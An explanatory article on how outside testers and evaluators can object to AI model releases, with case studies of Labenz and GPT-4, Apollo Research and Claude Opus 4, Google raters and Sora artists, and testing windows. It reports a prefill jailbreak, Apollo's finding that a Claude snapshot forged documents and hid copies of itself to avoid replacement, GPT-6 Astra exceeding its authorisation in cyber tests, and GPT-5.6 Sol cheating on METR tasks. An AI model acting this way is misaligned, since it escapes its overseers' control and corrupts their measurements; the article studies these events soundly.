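# How outside testers can object to the release of an AI model

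## Who tests AI models from outside, and who decides on release?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models, the software behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and decide when other people may use them. Before releasing a model, the company (the developer) tests it for dangerous abilities and bad conduct. For example, it checks whether the model can help somebody build a biological weapon and whether it tells users the truth about the work it has done. Outside testers do part of this testing. They are not the developer's employees, but they examine the model for the developer or with its permission. Much of their work is called red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. OpenAI has used outside red teamers since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2, according to its white paper *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming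 for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

Outside testers supply evidence about a model, and the developer decides whether to release it. This division causes trouble only when a tester concludes from the results that the model should not be released, or not yet.

### The kinds of outside tester

Developers invite individual experts to test models for their specialist knowledge, such as virology, law or a particular language. OpenAI reported for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it worked with more than 100 such experts, from 29 countries, before launching GPT-4o in 2024. For several months, they had access to saved versions of the model from different points in its training. The developer pays such experts, and they report to it, often by filling in a survey. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external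 testing* (2025), the company gave a panel of specialists a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which answers any request, even harmful ones. The specialists tried out their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

Raters hired through staffing companies do more routine work. The staffing company pays them out of the developer's fee. They typically work with the model through a labelling tool that gives them set tasks and collects their answers, so they may never deal with anyone at the developer. Ahmad and colleagues list individual experts, academic groups and specialist organisations as possible outside red teamers, but not these workers.

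Some evaluation firms sell testing to AI developers. Gray Swan attacks models with hostile prompts, and Irregular tests their hacking skills. The developer pays the firm, receives its results and may give it extensive access. For GPT-5, OpenAI let organisations that test cybersecurity and biosafety try the model with and without its safeguards. Some firms run the model in their own test environments, which carries risks. OpenAI has disclosed that a configuration mistake in one of Irregular's environments let models reach the public internet during tests that Irregular had meant to isolate from it. OpenAI says that payment never depends on what an assessor finds, but a firm that hopes for another contract may still hesitate to displease the developer.

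OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that some decline, "depending on their organizational philosophy", though it does not name them. Nonprofits have the most obvious reason to refuse, since a fee would count against their independence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI names METR and Apollo Research among its outside testers. METR, a research nonprofit, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, and Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming. Organisations of this kind test early snapshots of models, and several have read the model's written-out reasoning, which may show signs of deception that the final answer hides. They report to the developer and often publish under their own names afterwards. Even testers who refuse a fee depend on the developer's goodwill, because they need its permission to test an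 unreleased model.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Staff at these institutes share results with the developer, but can also report them to the government they work for. Embedded evaluators, finally, work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to its internal systems and staff.

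The terms of outside testing vary from case to case. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who share non-public information with outsiders usually do so through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Several of the paper's authors work at METR and Apollo Research, so they know such contracts first-hand and would also benefit from the larger role for auditors that the paper recommends.

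### A finding and an objection

A tester can hand over a finding, which is a report of what the model did in a test, or an objection, which is a statement that the release should be delayed, changed or stopped. Suppose a tester asks a model a hundred times, in varied wording, how to make a nerve agent. "The model gave usable instructions in 12 of 100 attempts" would be a finding, and "do not release this version" would be an objection.

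Anyone with the same model and prompts can check the finding that 12 of the 100 attempts produced instructions. An objection to release also depends on how much the instructions would help someone without a laboratory, whether the finished product's filters would catch those 12 answers, and how much risk the model's usefulness justifies. The 100 attempts don't establish any of these. Two testers can therefore agree on the number and disagree about the release, and a developer can fully accept the number, publish it, and release the model the same day.

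In a similar real case, the UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, the model went outside the limits of its assignment and attacked a software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs it did so after the testers had explicitly told it that anything not on their list was off limits. The institute published its report on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

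That finding is serious, but it does not settle whether OpenAI should have held the model back. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced its behaviour. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still called the behaviour concerning, because the model's reasoning about whether it was in a simulation was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had stated were real. Jackson (2026) quotes him in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Neither account includes a request from the institute for a delay.

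Existing forms for reporting problems with AI systems also collect findings. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each accepts some combination of vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents. The systems are mainly used for AI products already on the market, when it is too late to object to their release.

### What OpenAI wants from outsiders

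Ahmad and colleagues give four aims for outside red teaming, with examples of the first three. The first is to discover new risks. Testers of GPT-4o's speech function found instances where the model imitated the user's voice without being prompted to. The second is to test safeguards by trying to get round them. Testers of DALL-E 2 found that pictures of harmless things that look like something else could get past the block on sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the block before it deployed the system. The third is to bring in expertise, as when scientists judged how well the o1 models could plan biological experiments. The fourth is independence, since outside testers reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest" in the results.

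Outside findings do change products, sometimes before release. The white paper calls red teaming an input to risk assessment, but it describes no vote or veto for outsiders on release, and no step at which OpenAI asks them whether the model should go out. Its conclusion says that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks", meaning limits set by someone other than the developer.

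A year later OpenAI set out to explain how outside assessments "have shaped deployment decisions". It gave examples of extra evidence and improved methods, but none of a release that it delayed or cancelled on an outsider's advice.

### From the choice of testers to the system card

In OpenAI's published procedure, the company's own staff first decide which dangers to test for, then choose testers to match. For GPT-4 they gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, while for DALL-E 3 misinformation and bias mattered more. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that outsiders can widen the list or make it more specific once they arrive. This is their first chance to contribute, but some relevant views may already have been left out, because an expert on a danger that nobody at the company has thought of is unlikely to be invited.

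Next, the developer picks which version of the model outsiders will test. An early version without safeguards lets testers see the model's underlying capabilities, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that such results may be obsolete once the system changes. A late version with safeguards is closer to what users will meet, but it may still lack some of the monitoring and enforcement that surround the released product. If a tester finds something alarming in an early version, the developer can reply that it has since fixed the problem. That may be true, but the tester needs access to the newer version to check, and the developer decides whether to give it.

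In some campaigns OpenAI tells outside testers to explore as they choose, while in others it fixes the topics and threats in advance. The tester writes up the results, usually in a format that OpenAI has specified. Common elements are the prompt and the model's output, the category of the problem, a risk level (such as low, medium or high) and notes on how the tester arrived at that level. This lets a tester rate the danger of a single exchange, but the elements that Ahmad and colleagues list do not include a verdict on the model as a whole, so an objection would have to go into the notes or a separate message.

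After the campaign, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing company policy covers each example and, if so, whether the output breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Useful prompts become automated tests for later models. An outsider's view can easily be lost at this stage without anyone suppressing it, because a tester may think an answer is dangerous while company policy permits it and staff see no reason to change the policy. The white paper acknowledges that testers and developers may differ over what counts as safe or acceptable.

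In one documented case, a developer responded to outsiders' recommendations with reasons. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to learn what a malicious user might achieve. It then asked outside assessors to review the method over several weeks. OpenAI says it recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. A tester who objects to a release would want a similar response, but these recommendations concerned how to measure the risk, and OpenAI had asked for them.

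The evidence then goes to internal review. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend that the company deploy the model, test it further or strengthen its safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that this committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The framework gives outside testers no part in this process. Their results reach the advisory group as part of the evidence, presumably through the staff who ran the campaign.

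The review also covers a narrow set of risks. The framework deals with severe harm, by which it means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. If a tester thinks a model is unfit for release because it gives bad medical advice, OpenAI handles that concern outside this review.

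When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a system card, which reports on its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation that the company ran with Gray Swan on whether instructions hidden in web pages or documents can hijack the model. It also describes OpenAI's own "blocking" alignment evaluations, which come before its staff may use an Astra model internally. The developer writes the card, including its account of what outside testers found. Testers who want to publish their own account generally need the developer's approval under their non-disclosure agreements. Brundage and colleagues observe that readers can seldom tell from public documents whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding.

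### A release stopped late

A developer can still stop a release shortly before launch. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor, but "it didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Irish Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). In tests the model had sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used external tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

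No press report says that an outsider took part in the decision. The Irish Times attributes it to internal testing, and Mint credits OpenAI's own safety team with the findings. Some articles discussed the decision alongside the UK institute's results, which appeared the same week, but the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. An outside tester may have worked on 6.1 and commented on it privately, but the press coverage doesn't mention this.

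Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and thinks it was the right one. The news came at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its conference for software developers, and some users announced that they would switch to Anthropic. He objects to a private company making the choice at all, because every developer has a financial motive to have the best model on the market, and a competitor with the same test results might have released its model. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. He points out that OpenAI intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and that for now the public has to trust the company to correct the faults first.

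## What happened when outside testers objected?

According to press reports, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. In four earlier cases, the complaints came from outside the developer. An entrepreneur who had tested GPT-4 took his worries to OpenAI's board, and a research organisation advised Anthropic not to deploy a version of Claude Opus 4. Contract workers for Google warned Congress about the company's chatbot, and artists gave the public access to OpenAI's unreleased video generator. Their complaints were quite different, and only the research organisation advised a developer not to deploy a model.

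### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

In August 2022, Nathan Labenz was working on AI at Waymark, a company that makes video advertisements. OpenAI gave Waymark, a customer, a preview of the model it released the following March as GPT-4. Labenz thought the model was so powerful that he asked to join a safety review, and OpenAI added him to its red team. He writes in his essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023) that the team had about 30 members, half of them active. He tested the model for two months, 80 hours a week, without pay.

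The first version was helpful-only and had no safeguards. When Labenz played a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named some, with reasons for each. That was alarming, but OpenAI assured him it would not release the model in this form.

His objection rests more on his experience with a "safety" version that OpenAI supplied late in the project. OpenAI expected this version to refuse unsafe requests of every kind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with a podcast on global problems, Labenz said he asked it how to kill as many people as possible, and it refused. He then asked again and added the opening words of a cheerful reply, as if the model had already agreed, and it continued the reply and answered. Labenz calls this a basic trick and says every similar one he tried worked within minutes. OpenAI's staff told him they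 couldn't reproduce the problem, so he offered them screenshots.

He also asked whether OpenAI had set conditions the model must meet before release, and what the company would do if it could not control a stronger one. The staff said they had a plan but could not tell him about it.

Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch of GPT-4 because the good would far outweigh the bad. He objected to the state of the safeguards and to the company's direction, saying that the model was nowhere near under control and that, without progress on safety, the next generation might be too dangerous to release.

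Labenz warned the staff that he would have to tell somebody above them. By his account, they didn't forbid this or help him do it. He consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who advised him to speak to a member of OpenAI's board and keep the matter out of the press. They put him in touch with one. She had seen a demonstration of the model but had never used it, and said she was confident she could get access if she wanted it. Labenz urged her to try it herself and to find out whether the company's control over its models was keeping up with their power. She promised to look into it.

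Meanwhile, another member of the red team had told OpenAI about his conversations. The staff who ran the programme called him to a video meeting and removed him from the programme, saying he had been talking to people outside the company. The board member wrote to him that she had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and that she would pursue the matter internally from then on.

OpenAI had a reason for this apart from his opinion of the safeguards. He had described an unannounced model to outsiders, which most companies would treat as a breach of confidence. Nobody can say whether he would have kept his place if he had gone straight to the board. However, he went to his friends only after the staff had refused to answer him, and he needed their help to reach a board member.

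Labenz thought about going to a newspaper or a member of Congress, but decided to wait. A few weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, a weaker model. He tried his old prompts on it and found the safeguards far better than those he had tested. He took this as a sign that OpenAI was trying out its controls on a less capable model first, and wrote to the company to say he was pleased. In a later message he advised it to stop leaving its testers uninformed. He says the staff replied that they had learned from the first round and would do some things differently.

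Labenz told the full story on 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He doubts that his complaint had much to do with the dismissal. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, adds that almost everyone involved denied that the dispute was about a specific safety disagreement. By then Labenz thought much better of OpenAI, which had promised independent tests of its models before release and set up a large team to research how to control future AI. He also admits he had kept quiet partly for fear of damaging his relationship with the company, which still featured Waymark on its website.

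One problem that Labenz found in 2022 was still unresolved. He had prompted the model to trick a particular person into revealing sensitive information, adding that the model would go to jail if the victim noticed. He reported this to OpenAI in the required format. Every version of GPT-4 followed the prompt until November 2023, when a new version refused the original wording but still followed a milder one. Labenz repeated the test after each update and reported the results to OpenAI, which thanked him for the feedback.

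This is the easiest part of his story to check, since anyone with the prompt could have run it on the public model. The rest comes mainly from his own account. He doesn't name the OpenAI staff or the board member, and he gives their side only by reporting their replies. He warns that he has recalled the conversation with the board member so often that his memory of it may have changed.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

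In 2025 Anthropic contracted Apollo Research to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception, as a check on blind spots in Anthropic's own assessment. Apollo's advice became public within weeks, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model contains Apollo's summary of the results.

Apollo tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal against the wishes of the people in charge of it. Its researchers give the model a task at a fictional company, with access to files and commands, and arrange for the model to discover that its goal is under threat. They then count how often the model uses deception or sabotage instead of behaving honestly and accepting that it won't achieve the goal.

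Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) explains that the wording of the instructions makes a great difference. In the strong version, the researchers tell the model to achieve a goal, such as increasing the use of renewable energy, and add that nothing else matters. In the mild version, they only state the goal. In another test, they state no goal. The model learns that its developer will remove some of its abilities if it answers questions too well, and the researchers check whether it gives wrong answers on purpose.

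The early snapshot deceived more than any model Apollo had studied until then. Even with the mild instructions, it schemed at least occasionally in almost every test. In the most extreme case, a fictional farming company was about to replace it with a new model. It forged a legal commitment, with invented signatures, to its preferred animal welfare policy, hid copies of itself, and wrote programs meant to restore the policy after its removal. The plan would probably have failed even in the simulation, because the model had set up one of the programs incorrectly.

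Apollo told Anthropic that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe when it schemed. But because it schemed at such high rates, Apollo said, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". The system card's summary does not give those rates. The often-quoted 84 per cent blackmail figure comes from a different test, which Anthropic ran.

Anthropic accepted the findings. Its own staff had seen much the same behaviour in the snapshot, and it called the increase over the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". It was less sure what the results meant for real use, because most of Apollo's prompts instructed the model to pursue a goal at any cost, and none resembled the instructions a normal assistant would receive. Artificial details, such as a company called SocialMedia Co., also made the danger hard to judge.

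Anthropic traced most of the problem to the early snapshots being far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, which are the standing instructions that a business gives a model before any customer uses it. When a system prompt told one snapshot that it was a shopping assistant for illegal markets, it searched for weapons-grade nuclear material at the user's request. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only training dataset at that stage with examples of harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes to the training.

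Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The company's release policy required tests covering weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. Anthropic tested for deception in a separate alignment assessment, its first, which it described as a pilot. It concluded from this assessment that the remaining concerns did not amount to a major new risk.

### Testing the repaired model

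Apollo had objected to a snapshot, and Anthropic released a later version. The company acknowledged that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It believed that the model would now behave roughly like others already in use, mainly because of how it behaved in similar scenarios in Anthropic's own automated audit. In this audit, an AI system plays a person and tries to provoke the model into misconduct. The audit produced 414 transcripts of the final model, and Anthropic staff spent at least 20 hours reading transcripts from several snapshots. Anthropic also tested the model with system prompts for deceptive apps, such as a medical adviser that sells sham treatments. The early snapshots had followed these prompts almost every time, while the final model did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

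These are reasonable grounds for thinking the fault was much smaller. But the company that repaired the model also chose the evidence that the repair had worked. Apollo already had the tests that had exposed the problem, and outsiders would have trusted its results more. Apollo could also have looked for new problems in a second round of testing. The early snapshot obeyed harmful instructions so readily that this fault could explain almost anything it did, so testers could easily have missed a subtler problem.

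On 19 June 2025, four weeks after the release, Apollo published a comparison on seven tests, which included the early snapshot with Anthropic's permission. With the mild instructions or none, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot, a statistically significant drop. It still schemed more often than any model in Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's less powerful line. With the strong instructions, the released model did better than the snapshot on four tests and worse on three, and the overall rate of scheming did not change significantly.

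So the repair had only partly worked. Anthropic's view that the final model was in line with others looks too favourable when the model is compared with Anthropic's own Sonnet models. The result for the strong instructions is also hard to reconcile with the explanation that most of the problem came from obedience to system prompts, since strong instructions push the model hardest. The result and the explanation might still be compatible, because Anthropic had trained the model to resist harmful prompts, and a prompt about renewable energy sounds harmless. Either way, Anthropic could have obtained these figures before the release and explained them in the system card.

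They might not have changed Anthropic's decision, since Apollo was no longer sure that its advice had been right. Apollo had not known how Anthropic trained the model, what level of safeguards the company would require or which protections it would add before release. Apollo's tests also did not separate a model's ability to scheme from its inclination to do so, so a high score could reflect either. Apollo wrote that it found it hard to draw practical recommendations from such results.

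Apollo now described its advice as a "soft recommendation" to wait for further investigation and safety training. Readers could not have inferred this from the original sentence, which set no condition under which Apollo would drop its objection. Apollo admitted that people had sometimes misunderstood the sentence, and it proposed a better one that a developer could act on and outsiders could later check. In the new version, Apollo said that ordinary users would probably encounter some forms of deception, and that Anthropic should find out where the scheming came from and train the model further before deploying it.

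The public learned of the advice because Anthropic published it in the system card on the day of the release. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported it the next day. Fortune (2025) covered it a day after that and noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for publishing such documents late or not at all.

Apollo has continued to test models for Anthropic and other developers. The web page *Scheming research* lists and briefly summarizes 16 of its assessments up to July 2026. None of the summaries, including the one for Claude Opus 4, mentions advice about release, so the list doesn't show whether Apollo has objected again. In several later cases, including OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, Apollo tested a nearly final version, which makes it harder for the developer to reply that the released model is different. In February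 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The list doesn't give a reason, and declining to assess a model is not the same as objecting to its release.

### Google's raters

The raters who checked answers for Google's chatbot Bard had far less standing with the developer than Apollo did. One of them, Ed Stackhouse, worked for Appen, an Australian company that supplied Google with thousands of raters. Google had opened Bard to the public in March 2023, so he was assessing a product that people were already using.

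The raters complained mainly that they had too little time, as testers of OpenAI's models would in 2025. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported that internal documents set deadlines as short as three minutes for checking an answer. Under the instructions, raters were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and did not need to check the facts rigorously. One example concerned the correct dose of a drug for high blood pressure. In another news report, *Raters helped train Google's AI. But after speaking out, they were fired* (2023), Stackhouse's colleague Michelle Curtis described having five minutes to assess a detailed answer on the origins of the Civil War.

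The workers said they could reach Google only through a comments box attached to each task, and they did not know where their comments went. On 15 May 2023 Stackhouse wrote to the two senators leading a hearing on AI. He told them that raters often lacked the time to assess longer answers, and that the way companies exploited them could make Bard a "faulty" and "more dangerous product".

Appen dismissed Stackhouse, Curtis and four other raters on 31 May, about two weeks after the letter, citing "business conditions". The workers found this hard to believe because the company had just offered them bonuses to work longer hours. Minutes before the dismissal, they had received an unsigned copy of a non-disclosure agreement, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023).

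On 14 June the union complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the American agency that protects workers' right to organise. The union said in *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023) that it had named Google and Appen as joint employers. Google replied that it was not the raters' employer and that the matter was between them and Appen. Google also said that ratings did not directly change Bard's answers and were only one of its methods for improving accuracy. Some of the workers who worried about accuracy, it said, may have been rating tone or other qualities instead.

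On 23 June, nine days after the complaint, Appen told all six workers that they would get their jobs back, with back pay. The labour board's docket, *Google LLC and Appen as Joint Employers* (2023), lists the case as open and shows no ruling.

The reports confirm that Stackhouse warned Congress, lost his job and took part in a successful labour complaint, but not that he lost his job because of what he wrote about Bard's safety. The six workers had campaigned for better pay and conditions for almost a year, and in their complaint they accused the companies of punishing them for organising. They won their jobs back on the basis of their right to organise, and the union's announcement of the victory does not mention longer deadlines.

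Stackhouse continued to speak out, driving to Washington in September 2023 to tell lawmakers that they should trust Google's workers on AI rather than Google (*Statement from Ed Stackhouse*, 2023). His job came under threat in January 2024, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Appen that it would end all their contracts in March. The union estimated in *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024) that this would affect at least 2,000 workers. That is far more than the six who had complained, and the timing alone does not show that the cancellation was a reprisal.

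A similar dispute arose at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that employed about 1,400 raters for Google, according to The Nation (2025). Some of the raters had joined the Alphabet Workers Union and surveyed their colleagues about pay and conditions. Workers say GlobalLogic responded by banning the use of its internal social channels, which were important to people who worked from home. Ricardo Levario, one of the main organisers, kept using the channels, and the company dismissed him in February 2025.

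Levario says this happened only days after he filed a whistleblower complaint, according to the trade publication HR Grapevine (2025). He and others also filed complaints with the labour board. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes one that accused the company of stopping raters from discussing their pay and of dismissing one of them. Google again said that it was not the employer. The Nation argued that the workers had little hope because the Trump administration had left the labour board unable to act.

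These accounts are mostly about pay and the right to discuss it, and they don't mention a rater who asked Google to delay a model. They matter here because raters see many of a chatbot's mistakes, and a rater who wanted to object to a release would be in the same position. Google could refer the rater to the staffing company, which has no say over the release. Google has also disputed in other cases that it shares an employer's duties. *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC, as joint employers* (Murphy, Prouty and Mayer, 2026) describes how Google contested such a finding over contract staff at Accenture.

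### Artists with early access to Sora

In 2024 OpenAI gave several hundred artists free access to Sora, a system that makes videos from written descriptions, before it went on sale. On 26 November a group of them created a page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, where anybody could make videos using the artists' access. OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists after about three hours.

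The group explained in an open letter that hundreds of artists were finding faults and giving feedback for a very valuable company without pay, while only a few could hope to have their films shown. OpenAI also had to approve every video before an artist could share it. The artists thought the company wanted them more for publicity than for their criticism. They did not oppose the use of AI in art or argue that Sora was dangerous.

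OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that nobody was obliged to give feedback. It also said the artists had helped it decide on new features and safeguards. On 9 December, less than two weeks after the protest, it released Sora to paying customers.

The protest was mainly a labour dispute, with a secondary complaint about control. It would have made little sense as a safety objection, because someone who thinks a model is unsafe does not normally give the public access before the developer has finished the safeguards. The approval rule could still matter for safety. If a tester had found that Sora produced harmful videos, the rule would have barred the tester from sharing them without OpenAI's consent.

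### How far the four cases can be compared

None of these people had an agreed way to object and receive an answer. Labenz reached the board through friends, and Stackhouse wrote to senators he did not work for. The artists protested by using the access they had. Apollo could give advice in a report to its client, Anthropic, but Anthropic then decided how to respond, whether to ask for another test and whether to publish the advice.

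The individuals also fared worse than the organisation. Labenz lost his place on the red team, Stackhouse lost his job for a few weeks, and the artists lost their access. Apollo, by contrast, was testing another Anthropic model by September 2025. This may be because a developer needs specialists in AI deception more than it needs any single tester, or because Apollo took its concern only to its client, while the others went to outsiders. Four cases are too few to decide between these explanations.

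The cases also don't include an outside tester who examined the final version of a model, told the developer not to release it and saw the developer release it anyway. Labenz supported the launch of GPT-4, and Apollo's advice was about a version that Anthropic did not release. Stackhouse warned about Bard when it was already public, and the artists did not object to Sora's safety. The cases are therefore good evidence that an individual who objects can lose access or work, but much weaker evidence that developers ignore warnings about models they are about to release.

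Other objections may well have stayed private, so the public cases are a poor guide to how often outsiders object and a worse guide to how often they succeed. A developer that follows a tester's advice and postpones a release can give the public another reason for the delay, or never announce a date. A non-disclosure agreement may prevent a tester who objects and then gives in from talking about it. Labenz waited a year before telling his story, and Apollo's advice might never have become public if Anthropic had left it out of the system card.

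## How much time do outside testers get, and what can they establish in it?

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The company was about to release o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had recently given its own staff and outside groups just days to assess models, according to a summary of the article, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had about six months of testing before its release in 2023.

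People involved in the tests said the tests had become less thorough and lacked resources. One complaint concerned fine-tuning, in which testers train a model further on specialised material, such as biology, to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI had promised such tests, but the newspaper reported that it had run them only on older, weaker models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing snapshots instead of the finished model.

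City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* attributes the harshest comment, that the shorter testing was "reckless", to a current tester, who could be an employee or an outsider. Daniel Kokotajlo, who said that AI companies were "all in a rush", was a former OpenAI researcher. According to these accounts, outside groups had little time, but we can't be certain that any of the quoted complaints came from an outside tester.

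OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that the snapshots were almost identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard required fine-tuning tests.

The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates how much less time any single outsider now gets. GPT-4's whole testing period lasted six months, but Nathan Labenz, who joined early, tested the model for two. METR had about three weeks with o3, though the newspaper's sources may still be right that other groups had only days.

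### Testing windows since o3

Developers and evaluators sometimes state how long a test lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects such statements up to April 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the table below follows the passages the paper quotes from system cards and evaluators' reports. The last two rows come from METR's own summaries of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

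| Date | Model | Outside tester | Stated time | Version tested and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) | METR wrote of "only three weeks" |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks | First snapshot arrived four weeks before release |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Early snapshot (UK institute) |
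| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | Preliminary findings ten days after the first snapshot arrived |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK institute | Eight days | Began 11 days before release |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | Included at least two to three days of red teaming |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK institute | Three working days | Apollo also had access but gave no formal assessment |
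| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | US Center | One week | |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Eight days | Two snapshots, biology and biosecurity only |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not stated | Final snapshot and a "railfree" version; no robust measurement |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | Ten business days | Access through an API; five tasks; alignment not assessed |

These figures don't show a general trend. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, then seven with GPT-4.5 and about a week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Its later testing windows were longer, mostly two to three weeks. But the UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6.

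The sources also measure time differently, with some counting the days a tester had access and others the days from the start of an evaluation to its end. A week of access may include only two or three days of attacks on the model. Many developers state no duration, and they may be less willing to publish a short window than a long one. The safest conclusion is that outside testers commonly got between a few days and three weeks throughout the period. Only METR's access to GPT-5 came close to the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice calls appropriate for most evaluations.

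Outside testers can also get no time at all. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK institute would not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026), METR and a firm called Frontier Design still tested that model. The UK institute regained access in October, according to *AI #190* by the blogger thezvi. No testing window appears to be public for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* described in December as the latest frontier model.

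### What METR could conclude in 2026

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong because the model cheated, not because METR had too little time. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

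METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

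METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That inference is reasonable, but part of the evidence came from the company METR was examining. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's text. METR says it changed none of its conclusions at their request, though OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

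With more time, METR might have closed the loopholes in its tasks and run them again. METR also asked whether further training would teach future models to hide their misconduct better, but more time would not have answered that. METR wrote that nobody can check this in a traditional pre-release test, because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

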